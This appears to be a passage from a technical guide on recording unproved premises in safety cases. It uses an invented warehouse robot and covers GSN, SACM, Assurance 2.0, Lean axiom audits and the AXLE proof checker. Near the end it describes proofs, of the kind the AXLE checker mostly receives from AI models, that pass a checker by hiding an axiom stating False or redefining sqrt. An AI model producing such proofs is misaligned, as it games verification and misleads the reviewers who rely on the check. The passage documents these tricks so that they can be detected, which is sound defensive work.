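It is hard to be confident that a search has found every unstated premise, and it helps to have more than one searcher. In the audit of *Vero*'s specifications, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of 38 defects and OpenAI's Codex found 30. They had 25 in common, so Claude alone would have missed five of the 38 and Codex alone would have missed eight.

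The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many defects both searches missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If the two searches were independent and all the defects were equally easy to find, the expected total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which suggests both searches missed about two. The true number is probably higher, because some defects are hard for any searcher to find. A safety team could do the same calculation with two groups of reviewers, and keep looking if their lists barely overlap.

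Finding a new premise proves that a list of premises was incomplete, but no search can show that the list is complete. Kang and Kim make this point about searching for security holes, where a run of failures looks the same whether no hole exists or the searcher hasn't reached it yet. Their theorem concerns computer programs, not safety cases written in English, but the same reasoning applies. The exceptions are things that people can list in full, such as the conditions written into a theorem, but nobody can list every way in which a warehouse might differ from the model of it.

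A safety case therefore shouldn't claim without support that its list of premises is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby weren't sure they had found every source of doubt in one of their examples, so they added an entry called "other doubts" next to the two they had identified. The robot's developers could do the same, and record who searched, when, and with what methods, so that a later reviewer can try different ones.

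## Choosing a label for each premise and recording what it needs

The robot's developers now have a list of five unproved premises, which need different kinds of work. The premise about the braking delay mainly needs a new test after each software update. The premise that people stand still has no evidence, so the developers must either find some or change the design. An entry in a register can hold the details of each premise, and a short label can show readers which situation the premise is in. The labels in common use show this only partly.

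### Assumptions, context and justifications

Many engineers draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A GSN diagram shows claims as "goals" and evidence as "solutions", and the author can attach three other elements to the argument. Adelard, a company that makes software for drawing these diagrams, describes them roughly as follows:

- An assumption is a statement that supports the argument but has no support of its own in it.
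- Context defines a term or describes where the system operates.
- A justification gives the reason for arguing in a particular way, for example that a standard requires it.

Adelard suggests using an assumption either to show uncertainty or to show that another party is dealing with the claim. The diagram therefore looks the same whether the robot's developers are unsure that the floor is level or know that the warehouse operator has surveyed it.

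Context is easy to confuse with an assumption. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, whose working group maintains GSN, explains in *Relationship of GSN to SACM* that a context element may either refer to a document or describe the setting in words. "The floor is dry" looks like a description of the setting, but the robot may hit someone if it's false. A justification can also hide a premise. "We tested the robot empty because its load doesn't affect braking" explains a choice of test, but it also makes a claim about the robot that may be wrong.

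An author can choose the label by asking what happens if the statement is false. If the safety claim could then fail, the statement is a premise and belongs in an assumption or a goal. If readers would only misunderstand a word, it is context. Reviewers don't have to accept the author's choice, since the GSN ontology published by fortiss, a German research institute, allows a defeater to challenge any of these three elements.

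### Claim states in SACM

The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a common format for exchanging safety cases between tools. Version 2.3, from October 2023, is still the formal version, although OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) introduced a beta of version 2.4 in September. In version 2.3, every claim has one of six states, which OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* defines. The robot examples are invented.

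| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The default: readers can expect a supporting argument | The brakes act within 0.4 s, with a timing report attached |
| Needs support | The author knows that support is still missing | Worn tyres brake as well as new ones, before anyone has tested them |
| Assumed | The author deliberately offers no support | A person in the path stands still |
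| Axiomatic | The author considers further argument unnecessary | A shorter delay never lengthens the stopping distance |
| Defeated | Counter-evidence or a counterargument defeats the claim | The robot always brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more, after a log shows 1.2 |
| As cited | The claim takes its state from another claim that it cites | The battery lasts a full shift, argued in the supplier's case |

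"Axiomatic" is a risky label because, in practice, reviewers take it to mean they shouldn't ask for more. It is unrelated to the axioms of a proof assistant. According to SCSC's document, a GSN assumption becomes an assumed claim in SACM, but a justification becomes an axiomatic claim, as does context that describes the setting in words. So if a developer writes "the floor is dry" as context, the translation turns an untested premise into a claim that needs no further argument. The translation program in the document's annex doesn't set this state for context, so the same claim would apparently get the default, "asserted", which leads readers to expect a supporting argument.

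A single list of states also forces authors to choose between labels that can both be true. Suppose the developers assume people stand still, and a video then shows someone walking towards the robot. In version 2.3 they have to replace "assumed" with "defeated", so the record no longer shows that the claim was made without support. Robert Martin of MITRE, an American research organisation, raised this kind of problem with OMG, arguing that "defeated" and "as cited" are separate ideas that don't belong in the list.

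OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, a draft annex for version 2.4, keeps only the labels "asserted", "assumed" and "axiomatic". Authors could mark any part of an argument as defeated, and any element as needing development, whatever its other label. This would allow an element to be both assumed and in need of development, although Luke Emmet of Adelard wrote in an early OMG issue that nothing should be both assumed and "to be supported". His objection makes sense if "assumed" means that the author has finished with the claim. But developers often assume something for now and plan to test it later, and recording both facts seems useful.

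Another draft, OMG's *Argument Context*, would reduce the confusion about context. It follows a proposal by Graydon and defines an optional kind of context that only explains how to read a phrase. In its example, "routine" use of an insulin pump means use that complies with the pump's user guide. "The floor is dry" wouldn't fit this form because it doesn't explain a phrase.

SACM's states apply to links between claims as well as to claims. For a premise such as "whatever the network can do in the tests it can also do in the warehouse", the author can therefore mark the step from test results to warehouse performance as assumed. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) builds SACM into the proof assistant Isabelle and stores these states as data. The tool gives an error if an author links to a claim that doesn't exist,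 but it can't check whether "assumed" was the right label.

### How an Assurance 2.0 argument may end

A label has more effect if it determines whether the case is finished. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, has a rule of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, allow each branch of a finished argument to end in only four ways:

- evidence
- an assumption
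- a residual risk
- a reference to a completed subcase, meaning a finished argument about part of the system.

A claim that still needs support therefore keeps the case open, whereas an assumption lets it close.

This gives developers under deadline pressure a reason to call a claim an assumption. The rule for residual risks is stricter, because Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to eliminate all but the negligible ones. The risk that someone walks towards the robot clearly isn't negligible, but the developers could write "assumption: people stand still" and the argument would be allowed to end there. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper had treated an assumption as a claim that needs evidence, and it would be sensible to keep that requirement for any assumption the developers could test themselves. They could then reserve unsupported assumptions for matters that someone outside the project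 has agreed to handle, such as a clothing rule the warehouse operator enforces.

### Koomullil's four tiers

None of these labels shows whether anybody could ever prove the premise. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, sorts premises largely on this basis. The preprint is about software that surrounds a large language model, for instance a program that finds documents, has the model answer a question from them, and checks the answer before releasing it. Koomullil doesn't try to prove that the model is right. The proofs, written in the proof assistant Lean, cover the ordinary code around the model, and each declares by name the outside premises it relies on. These premises fall into four tiers:

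1. Kernel axioms are the three basic axioms of Lean, which much of ordinary mathematics in Lean also uses.
2. Mathematical placeholders are standard theorems that Lean's mathematics library doesn't yet contain in the right form. One is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of random samples is likely to stray from its expected value.
3. Cryptographic assumptions include the premise that nobody can find two files with the same hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file.
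4. Machine-learning and human judgements include the premise that a model correctly decides whether a document supports a claim, or that an expert was right to approve something.

The tiers call for different work. Once a mathematician proves a missing lemma, it stops being a premise. Nobody can prove that a language model always understands documents correctly, because that would require a formal definition of what the documents mean. Someone has to collect evidence for that premise, state where it applies and keep checking it. A reviewer who sees 30 unproved premises will want to know how many are unfinished lemmas and how many are judgements about the world.

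Koomullil lists five fourth-tier premises, each with a statement, the evidence it needs, the conditions under which it applies and a schedule for rechecking it. One is that a model correctly judges whether each document supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. To support this premise, the developer has to compare the model's judgements with those of experts in the relevant field. It applies only to documents from that field, of a length the model has trained on. The developer repeats the evaluation every month and whenever the model or the document collection changes.

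Koomullil expects premises in the third tier to disappear too, once someone has formalised the cryptography. This is doubtful for the premise about hashes, which is that nobody can find two files with the same hash. Such files must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. Writing the hash function in Lean would let someone prove that it always gives the same result for the same file, but researchers have no proof that matching files are hard to find for any hash function in common use. It would be safer to assume that this premise will stay unproved.

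The tiers also leave out premises hidden in definitions. Koomullil's proofs about the actions of AI agents use no axioms, but they still rely on people's definition of a safe action. In a test on a set of files, the program that checked each action blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns and a target of 95%. The program applied the definition correctly, but the definition left out some of the conditions for a safe action.

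### A separate scale for results

Koomullil also uses a second scale with four values, which the abstract calls "four-tier" and which readers could easily confuse with the tiers of premises. It describes how far the work on a theorem or definition has got:

- Compiled: Lean has checked it.
- Specified: someone has stated precisely what to prove, but hasn't yet done so in Lean.
- Architecturally enforced: the program's data types build in the requirement.
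- Conjectural: the argument is still informal.

A compiled theorem can rest on fourth-tier premises. For example, Lean has checked a theorem that the software holds back an answer if the documents contradict too much of it. The proof assumes that a model has correctly split the answer into separate claims and correctly compared each one with the documents. If the model misreads a document, the software may release a contradicted answer even though the theorem is compiled. A safety case that uses both scales should put them in separate columns.

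### The same statements under each scheme

The differences are easier to see when all the schemes label the same statements. Koomullil designed the tiers for language-model software, so they fit the robot only loosely.

| Statement | GSN | SACM 2.3 | Assurance 2.0 | Koomullil's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stopping distance is at most 1.35 m within the stated bounds (proved) | Goal with a solution | Asserted | Claim resting on evidence | A theorem, so no tier |
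| The brakes act within 0.4 s (timed over thousands of stops) | Goal with a solution | Asserted | Claim resting on evidence | Closest to the fourth |
| A person in the path stands still (no evidence) | Assumption | Assumed | Assumption | Closest to the fourth |
| Worn tyres brake as well as new ones (tests planned) | Undeveloped goal | Needs support | Not a permitted ending | Closest to the fourth |

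GSN, SACM and Assurance 2.0 give the proved statement and the timed one the same label, so a reader has to check the evidence to tell them apart. Koomullil's tiers separate the theorem from everything else but group a well-tested delay with a complete guess. A safety case that contains proofs therefore needs to record both what could settle a premise and what supports it now. OMG's *Advanced Arguments*, a draft for SACM 2.4, allows custom states, so a project that uses SACM may eventually be able to add its own, such as "proved".

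### What to record about each premise

A label is too short to hold everything a reviewer needs. The developers can keep a register, which is simply a table of the unproved premises, and refer to its entries from the argument. A useful entry has seven fields:

- Exact wording: a statement that is either true or false, with its numbers and conditions.
- Kind: whether the premise concerns mathematics, a machine, a learned component or people's behaviour.
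- Claims that depend on it: what the developers must reconsider if the premise fails.
- Evidence: what anyone has measured, and under what conditions.
- Owner: one person who has the authority to act if the premise fails.
- What would show it false: an observation that the owner could actually make.
- Review date: a day, along with any events that should bring the review forward.

The conditions need particular care, because a premise can hold for some inputs and fail for others. One of Koomullil's methods relies on the premise that changing a text's meaning moves its numerical representation further than rewording it does. This held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries that Koomullil chose to be difficult. An entry that gave only an average would mislead people who use short queries.

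Some projects also rate each premise. A UK government project's *Assumptions and caveats log* rates every assumption red, amber or green twice, once for its quality and once for its effect on the results. Separate ratings help because a poorly supported premise may have little effect on the results. The Uncertainty Project's *Assumptions* offers a template for the last two fields, where the author writes what is uncertain, what the team will assume, and what evidence, by what date, would make the team reconsider.

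### Entries for the robot

Three claims in the robot's safety case depend on the unproved premises. The speed claim is that the robot never travels faster than 1.5 m/s. The distance claim is that it travels no more than 1.35 m after detecting a person before it stops, and the safety claim is that it stops before it touches them.

Each assumption should be a single unambiguous statement, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*. The premise about people in the robot's safety argument combines two assumptions, that they stand still and that nobody steps close to the robot, so it gets two entries here.

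| Premise | Exact wording | Kind | Claims that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Anyone the network detects in the robot's path stays where they are until it has stopped | People | Safety |
| Stepping in | Nobody steps into the path less than 2.0 m in front of a moving robot | People | Safety |
| Detection | The network detects every person in the path at 2.0 m or more, in any clothing or posture, with the warehouse lights on | Learned component | Safety |
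| Braking | Once the brakes act, the robot slows by at least 1.5 m/s every second, wherever it drives and whatever it carries | Machine | Distance, safety |
| Delay | The brakes act within 0.4 s of a detection | Machine | Distance, safety |
| Wheel-speed sensor | The sensor never reads below the robot's true speed | Machine | Speed, distance, safety |

The remaining fields might look like this:

| Premise | Evidence | Owner | What would show it false | Next review |
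|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | None; the staff handbook tells people to stand still | Warehouse manager | Video of one person walking towards a braking robot | Before the robot starts work |
| Stepping in | None | Warehouse manager | Video of one person stepping out from behind a shelf less than 2.0 m ahead | Before the robot starts work |
| Detection | 3,000 test approaches to 40 people, none of them crouching | Head of the vision team | One person already in the path whom the network detects at less than 2.0 m | 1 December 2026, or when anyone retrains the network |
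| Braking | 500 stops on a dry, level floor with new tyres | Maintenance manager | One stop at less than 1.5 m/s² | 1 December 2026, or when the tyres or floor change |
| Delay | 4,000 timed stops, the slowest taking 0.31 s | Control engineer | One delay of more than 0.4 s | 1 March 2027, or at the next software update |
| Wheel-speed sensor | One comparison with a laser speed meter, at installation | Maintenance manager | A laser reading above the sensor's | 1 November 2026, or at the next wheel change |

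Some problems are obvious once the entries are complete. For example, the braking premise covers every place the robot drives, but the evidence comes only from a dry, level floor. If the developers narrow the premise to match the evidence, the argument needs a further premise that the robot drives only on dry, level floors, and someone at the warehouse has to be responsible for that premise.

No evidence supports the two premises about people, and a day of video would probably show that both are false. The developers shouldn't leave them in the register as accepted assumptions. For the first, they could allow for people who walk, as in the earlier calculation, which requires detection at more than 3.03 m. That wouldn't help with someone who steps out from behind a shelf, but a barrier at the end of each aisle might.

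### Common mistakes

Vague wording is probably the easiest mistake to make. The previous version of the sensor premise was "the wheel-speed sensor reads correctly", but every sensor has some error, and the wording doesn't limit it. If the developers decide that a reading 5% too low still counts as correct, the robot's true speed could be 1.5 / 0.95, or about 1.58 m/s. It would then need about 1.46 m to stop, so the theorem's bound of 1.35 m would no longer apply. They can redo the proof with the higher speed or calibrate the sensor so that it never reads low. The register uses the second option, which only works if the maintenance manager knows that the sensor is meant to read slightly high.

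Another mistake is to record a measurement as the premise. "The robot passed 500 braking tests" will stay true however badly the brakes wear, but the argument depends on the premise that "the robot slows by at least 1.5 m/s every second". Assurance 2.0 guards against this mistake by separating a "measured claim", which states what the tests found, from a "useful claim", which states what this means for the system. A reviewer can then ask whether the step from the first to the second holds on wet floors or with worn tyres.

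Developers can also mark a premise as "assumed" when it should be "needs support". A reviewer can guard against this by asking whether the developers could have tested the premise in the time they had. An afternoon of testing old tyres would settle the premise about worn tyres, so it shouldn't be marked "assumed".

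## Keeping unproved premises apart in the written argument

The robot's register lists the claims that depend on each premise, but people who read only the argument need to see those dependencies too. If the premise "a person in the path stands still" appears halfway through a paragraph about stopping distances, readers may think the whole conclusion has been proved. Authors can arrange the argument to prevent this in several ways, all of which take extra work.

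### Side-claims

In Assurance 2.0, each step of the argument derives a parent claim from subclaims. A side-claim states the condition under which the subclaims guarantee the parent. Bloomfield and Rushby draw the side-claim in a different position and colour from the subclaims.

The parent claim for the robot is that it stops before it touches a person. One subclaim is that the network detects people at 2.0 m or more, and another is that the robot travels at most 1.35 m after a detection. Because a person might walk into the gap, the parent claim follows from these subclaims only with the side-claim that people in the path stand still and nobody steps in closer than 2.0 m.

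If W is the side-claim, S is all the subclaims together and C is the parent, the step has the form:

W → (S → C), which is equivalent to (W and S) → C

A side-claim is logically another premise, drawn separately only to make the argument easier to read. The developers can support the side-claim with its own argument or leave it as an explicit assumption.

Side-claims are also useful when a step divides a problem into parts. If the developers argue that the robot is safe because they have dealt with each hazard, the side-claim has to be that they found all the hazards and considered them individually and in combination. Checking the robot's delay and its brakes separately, for example, wouldn't be enough to support the side-claim.

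When nobody can think of a side-claim that would make a step strictly valid, Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper allows authors to mark the step as inductive. Authors who do this must acknowledge the gap and give it special attention. An inductive mark is less useful than a side-claim because it doesn't identify what is missing.

The main drawback is that someone has to write and review every side-claim, and usually support it with evidence. Software can't do much of this work. The tool that Bloomfield and Rushby describe treats each claim as a unit and doesn't interpret its wording, so a person has to notice when a side-claim is missing.

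### A separate confidence argument

Safety arguments can become very long when authors add every reason to trust every test. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed writing two arguments. The safety argument explains why the system is safe, and a separate confidence argument explains why readers should trust the safety argument's structure and evidence.

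According to Rushby, black squares on the diagram show where the two arguments connect. An author can put a square on the link to evidence, a reasoning step or a context element. For example, the robot's safety argument would cite 4,000 timed stops as evidence that the brakes act within 0.4 s. A square on that link would lead to the reasons for trusting the timer.

Rushby accepts this arrangement only for evidence. He says the reason why some subclaims establish their parent claim is part of the safety argument, so it shouldn't be moved elsewhere. He also sees no use for confidence in context, because he thinks context should only define terms, and a definition can't be right or wrong. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) reject the separate argument altogether. They argue that if every step states its justification,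 confidence in the justification and the premises already gives confidence in the conclusion.

The idea has survived these objections in some form. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) has a chapter on a "risk-confidence-conformance approach".

Authors may move unproved premises into the confidence argument, where someone reading only the safety argument won't see them. For example, they could easily present "Worn tyres brake as well as new ones" as a comment on the quality of the braking tests. A sensible rule would be to keep every premise about the robot, the warehouse or the people in the safety argument, and to use the confidence argument only for how the engineers measured things.

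The two are hard to separate completely. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* gives the example of an aviation guideline that requires developers to determine the longest time their software can take to run. Nobody can determine this with certainty, so the limits of the timing evidence affect how far anyone can trust the safety claim. The same is true of the robot's delay, since the robot may still stop more slowly than it did in any test.

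### Modules and contracts

In a large system, the suppliers of different components may each make assumptions about the others' work. A contract makes a component's assumptions explicit and pairs them with a guarantee of what the component will do if they hold. McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian company DNV, build a safety case out of such contracts.

The safety argument uses two kinds of module. A component module contains the argument that a component's guarantee holds if its assumptions do. Specialists in that component can write it without knowing the rest of the system. A refinement module contains the argument that one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumptions.

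Suppose a supplier guarantees that the robot's new brakes slow it by at least 1.6 m/s² on a dry, level floor. The stopping-distance module assumes at least 1.5 m/s² wherever the robot drives. The supplier's number is higher, but the guarantee doesn't cover ramps or wet floors, so the refinement argument fails. The developers could fix the argument with a guarantee from the warehouse operator that the robot drives only on dry, level floors. If nobody will guarantee this, it remains an assumption of the whole system and belongs in the register.

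Contracts can go wrong when assumptions are circular. Imagine a faster version of the robot with these two contracts:

- The controller slows the robot to 1.5 m/s before it comes near a person, provided that the network detects the person in time.
- The network detects people in time, provided that the robot is moving at no more than 1.5 m/s near them, because its camera images blur at higher speeds.

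The case is incomplete even though each assumption matches the other component's guarantee. A robot that drives towards people at 2.5 m/s and detects none of them satisfies both contracts, because neither assumption is true. The developers could remove the circularity by capping the speed at 1.5 m/s everywhere, as the real controller does.

To find circular reasoning in a large safety case, the team can list the statements that each statement relies on. They cross out every statement that relies on nothing, then keep crossing out statements that rely only on crossed-out ones until none remain to cross out. Any statement left is part of a circle or relies on one.

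It is important to do this with statements rather than whole components, because a loop between components doesn't always make the argument circular. In McGeorge and Glomsrud's worked example, the system depends on component 3, which depends on component 2, which depends on the system. Component 2 needs only something the system assumes about its surroundings, not the system's guarantee, so no statement supports itself.

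To prevent circular reasoning within a single step, Rushby suggests that readers interpret each subclaim assuming only the *earlier* subclaims in that step. Two subclaims then can't each assume the other.

Contracts add a good deal of structure: the worked example has only three components and one overall guarantee, but its safety case needs eight modules. Designing the safety case also requires an understanding of contract theory, and specialists must still judge whether the contracts cover everything that matters. In return, the developers can often reuse modules after a change. If the supplier replaces the brakes, the developers need a new brake module and a new refinement argument, but the module that calculates the stopping distance can stay the same. McGeorge and Glomsrud draw on industry experience but don't measure how much work this saves.

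### Tokeneer in Isabelle/SACM

A safety case can also keep its proofs and its informal claims in one file that a machine checks. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) does this for Tokeneer, a system that checks a visitor's card and, if necessary, their fingerprint before it unlocks the door to a secure area. Tokeneer's original developers had used formal methods, and the system had passed an independent security assessment.

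Tokeneer has six security requirements. The first is roughly that the door unlocks only for someone with valid credentials or when a guard overrides the lock. In an earlier version of the work, Nemouchi and colleagues divided the claim that Tokeneer meets this requirement into three smaller claims:

- The formal model describes Tokeneer correctly.
- The formal requirement means the same as the English one.
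- The model satisfies the formal requirement.

Only the last can be proved, and people have to review the others. In the 2020 version, the claim that the formal requirement is a valid translation is labelled "assumed", while the proved claim links to its theorem in Isabelle. A reader can therefore see in the same file which part rests on proof and which on human judgement.

The argument is written outside Isabelle's logic so that it can include ordinary explanations. Isabelle still catches links to missing claims and checks that each item has the right type. If someone deletes a theorem or changes the model so that its proof fails, errors also appear wherever the argument relies on that theorem.

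These checks don't show whether one claim supports another. The published 2020 listing reverses an inference in the diagram it translates. In the diagram, the proved claim supports the overall claim about Tokeneer, but the listing gives the overall claim as the premise and the proved claim as the conclusion. Isabelle reported no error because both items exist and both are claims. The listing also no longer includes the claim that the model describes Tokeneer correctly, and a program that checks references can't detect that a claim is missing if nothing refers to it.

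The model has 60 state variables and 38 main operations, and the authors had to add conditions missing from the original specification before they could prove the first requirement. They proved three of the six requirements, but only for the specification, not for the program that runs on the door. They couldn't properly prove the second requirement, which concerns the hours when a user may enter. In the original formal version, Tokeneer's internal clock can't advance during the relevant operation, so a statement about time could be trivially true. A reviewer of the "assumed" claim should look for this kind of mistake.

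### A dependency table for the robot

With any of these methods, a reader may have to follow several steps to find out what the top claim depends on. A dependency table shows this directly. The table below lists the robot's unproved premises in rows and the claims about the robot in columns. It includes the speed, distance and safety claims from the register, as well as the proved claim that the controller never commands more than 1.5 m/s.

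"Direct" means the argument for the claim uses the premise itself, and "inherited" means the claim relies on another claim that needs the premise.

| Unproved premise | Commanded speed | True speed | Distance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker accepts only genuine proofs | Direct | Inherited | Direct | Inherited |
| Wheel-speed sensor | – | Direct | Inherited | Inherited |
| Braking | – | – | Direct | Inherited |
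| Delay | – | – | Direct | Inherited |
| Detection | – | – | – | Direct |
| Standing still | – | – | – | Direct |
| Stepping in | – | – | – | Direct |

The developers build the table by entering the direct dependencies first. The distance claim relies on the true-speed claim, so it inherits every premise in that claim's column. The safety claim then inherits every premise of the distance claim.

Suppose a test shows that the network detects a crouching person only at 1.5 m. The detection row has an entry only under "Safety", so only the safety claim loses its support. The robot still keeps to 1.5 m/s and stops within 1.35 m of a detection, and the developers don't need to repeat work on those claims. If the wheel-speed sensor reads low instead, the true-speed, distance and safety claims all lose their support.

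A claim that falls in this way has lost its support but may still be true, as with a sustained defeater. The robot would stop 0.15 m short of the crouching person if they kept still, but the case no longer gives any reason to expect the same for someone the network detects at 1.2 m.

The safety column has an entry in every row, so nobody should describe the robot as "proved safe". Even the commanded-speed claim depends on the proof checker.

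The table is correct only if each claim needs all of its premises. If the robot also had a laser scanner that could stop it independently, the safety claim would need only the network or the scanner to work, not both, and the developers would have to note this in that row. The table also doesn't show how small errors add up. It goes out of date when the argument changes, so it is best to generate it from the links in the argument.

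### Signs that a premise has escaped

The most common problem is probably that one premise appears in two places with different wording. One engineer might write "the brakes achieve 1.5 m/s² in all operating conditions" and another "the robot slows by 1.5 m/s² on warehouse floors". If the robot then fails a braking test on a wet floor, the maintenance manager might correct only the first sentence, and the claims that depend on the second would appear unaffected. To avoid this, the safety case should state each premise once, with an identifier, and use that identifier everywhere else.

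Software may eventually help find such duplicates. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses logic programming to analyse the meaning of Assurance 2.0 cases. Bloomfield and Rushby have taken part in experiments where a language model rewrites each claim as an object, a property and an environment. The two sentences about brakes would then have the same object and property, and a reviewer could compare "all operating conditions" with "warehouse floors".

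An empty row in the dependency table is another warning, because either the argument doesn't need the premise or somebody forgot to record where it is used. A row with an entry in every column can also be a problem. A full row is reasonable for a premise about the proof checker, but a premise such as "the warehouse uses the robot as intended" probably combines several premises that need separate owners and tests.

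The developers can test this arrangement by choosing a premise and asking a colleague who didn't write the case to assume the premise is false. The colleague uses only the written argument to list the claims that would lose their support, and the developers compare this list with the table. If the two differ, either the table is wrong or the argument doesn't show the dependency clearly enough.

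## Isolating premises inside a machine-checked proof

The robot's developers filled in their dependency table by hand. A proof assistant such as Lean can do some of this work for the parts of the case that are proofs, because it tracks every theorem and axiom that a proof uses. Whether it shows a particular premise depends on where the author wrote that premise.

### Hypothesis or axiom

An author can write an unproved premise into the theorem itself as a hypothesis, so that the theorem has the form "if this holds, then that follows". The alternative is to declare it as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof and makes available to every later proof. This is the robot's safety theorem in Lean-style code, with every premise as a hypothesis:

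```lean
theorem robot_stops
    (v t a d w : ℝ)
    (h_fwd    : 0 ≤ v)
    (h_speed  : v ≤ 1.5)
    (h_delay  : t ≤ 0.4)
    (h_brakes : 1.5 ≤ a)
    (h_detect : 2.0 ≤ d)
    (h_still  : w = 0) :
    v * t + v^2 / (2 * a) + w < d := by
  -- a few lines of algebra go here
```

- `theorem robot_stops` gives the theorem a name, so that later proofs can use it.
- `(v t a d w : ℝ)` introduces five real numbers: the robot's speed, the delay, the deceleration, the person's distance when the network detects them, and how far they then walk towards the robot before it stops.
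- `h_fwd` and `h_speed` put the true speed between 0 and 1.5 m/s.
- `h_delay` and `h_brakes` are the premises about the delay and the brakes.
- `h_detect` puts the person at least 2.0 m away. This line covers two entries in the register, because it is false if the network detects someone late and also if someone steps in close.
- `h_still` is the premise that the person stands still.
- The next line is the conclusion. The distance that the robot and the person cover between them is less than the gap, so they don't touch.
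- `by` starts the proof, and the comment stands for the algebra.

In the other version, the premise about standing still is an axiom:

```lean
axiom w : ℝ
axiom still : w = 0

theorem robot_stops_ax
    (v t a d : ℝ)
    (h_fwd : 0 ≤ v) (h_speed : v ≤ 1.5) (h_delay : t ≤ 0.4)
    (h_brakes : 1.5 ≤ a) (h_detect : 2.0 ≤ d) :
    v * t + v^2 / (2 * a) + w < d := by
  -- the same algebra
```

The line `axiom w : ℝ` introduces a real number without giving its value, and `axiom still : w = 0` assumes without proof that the number is zero. The rest is the same, except that the theorem no longer includes `h_still`.

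Logically the two versions are very close. If T is the theory that Lean starts with, A is the premise and B is the conclusion, then:

T together with A proves B, exactly when T alone proves (A → B)

The difference appears when someone reuses the theorem. Suppose a colleague wants to prove that a whole fleet of robots is safe. If she uses `robot_stops`, Lean won't accept the step until she supplies a proof that the person's `w` is zero. She can't prove this, so she has to write it into her own theorem as a premise, where her readers will see it. Using `robot_stops_ax` requires no such proof, so her theorem can end up with no mention of people standing still.

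Hypotheses are also easier to change. The robot has 0.65 m to spare, so the developers could replace `w = 0` with `w ≤ 0.6` and the theorem would still hold. Lean would then flag every later proof that relied on the old wording. If somebody walks towards the robot, `robot_stops` is still true but doesn't apply to that encounter, whereas the axiom is false and every theorem built on it becomes suspect.

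*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes LARA, a language for writing research arguments that a program can check. In one example, someone moves an argument that depends on an assumed axiom to a setting where that axiom is unavailable. The deduction is still correct, but the claim loses its support. LARA therefore checks whether a deduction is correct separately from whether readers should currently accept its conclusion. This is also a good way to treat a safety theorem whose premise has failed.

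People usually choose an axiom for convenience. If 200 theorems need the same six premises, writing them out each time makes the theorems harder to read. It is better to group the six premises under one name, such as `WarehouseConditions`, and give every theorem that single hypothesis. Readers have to look up the name once, but they can see that each theorem has conditions.

### What an axiom audit reports

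Lean's command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For `robot_stops`, it would list only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Roughly, these state that two statements are equal if they imply each other, that one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and that one may treat equivalent objects as equal. Lean's reference manual describes all three as standard and benign. For `robot_stops_ax`, the list would also include `w` and `still`.

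The audit also finds unfinished proofs. An author who can't yet prove a step can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will accept the theorem with a warning. Lean turns `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, so `sorryAx` appears in the list for every theorem that depends on the gap. The list is useful because the warning appears only where someone wrote `sorry`. According to the Lean manual, the editor can show a blue double check mark next to a theorem that relies on an unfinished one.

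A proof can also rest on an axiom because Lean ran compiled code to save time on a long calculation. The proof then depends on the compiler being correct. Some of He and Liu's examples do this, as they disclose, but their main theorems use only the three standard axioms.

The command lists the names of axioms but not their statements. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the list includes a harmless-looking axiom called `hello_world`. The axiom states `False`, and the file uses it to prove that 1 = 2. A reviewer should therefore look up the statement of every axiom outside the standard three.

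Even after a clean audit, people still have to find several kinds of premise themselves. The audit doesn't list hypotheses, so its output for `robot_stops` looks the same as its output for a theorem with no conditions about people. An author could even include the conclusion among the hypotheses, or use hypotheses that contradict each other, without changing that output. Reviewers still have to read the full statement, which they can print with `#check`.

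A definition can be wrong too. In another example from Xin and colleagues, a file defines its own `sqrt` function that returns its input unchanged. The file then proves `sqrt 4 = 4` without any suspicious axiom. The theorem looks like a false statement about square roots, but it is true of the new function.

The formal statement may also be a poor translation of the requirement. Suppose the camera sits 0.7 m behind the robot's front edge and the network measures distances from the camera. When `d` is 2.0, the person is only 1.3 m from the front edge. The robot needs up to 1.35 m to stop, so it can hit the person even though the theorem is correct.

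The premise about people standing still could disappear in the same way. If the author had left out `w` and proved only that the robot's stopping distance is less than `d`, the theorem would contain no hypothesis or axiom about people walking. Only someone who compared the formula with a real warehouse would notice the omission.

### Rules for admitting axioms

Three systems from 2026 run axiom audits automatically, with different rules about which axioms a proof may use.

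AXLE has the strictest rule. It is a cloud service from Axiom Math, a company that uses AI to prove theorems, and it mostly checks proofs written by AI models. The user supplies one file with the statements to prove and another with the proposed proofs. Its `verify_proof` tool rejects a proof that contains `sorry`, uses any axiom beyond the standard three, or proves a different statement from the one in the first file. Comparing the statements catches the fake `sqrt`, as long as the first file defines `sqrt` correctly.

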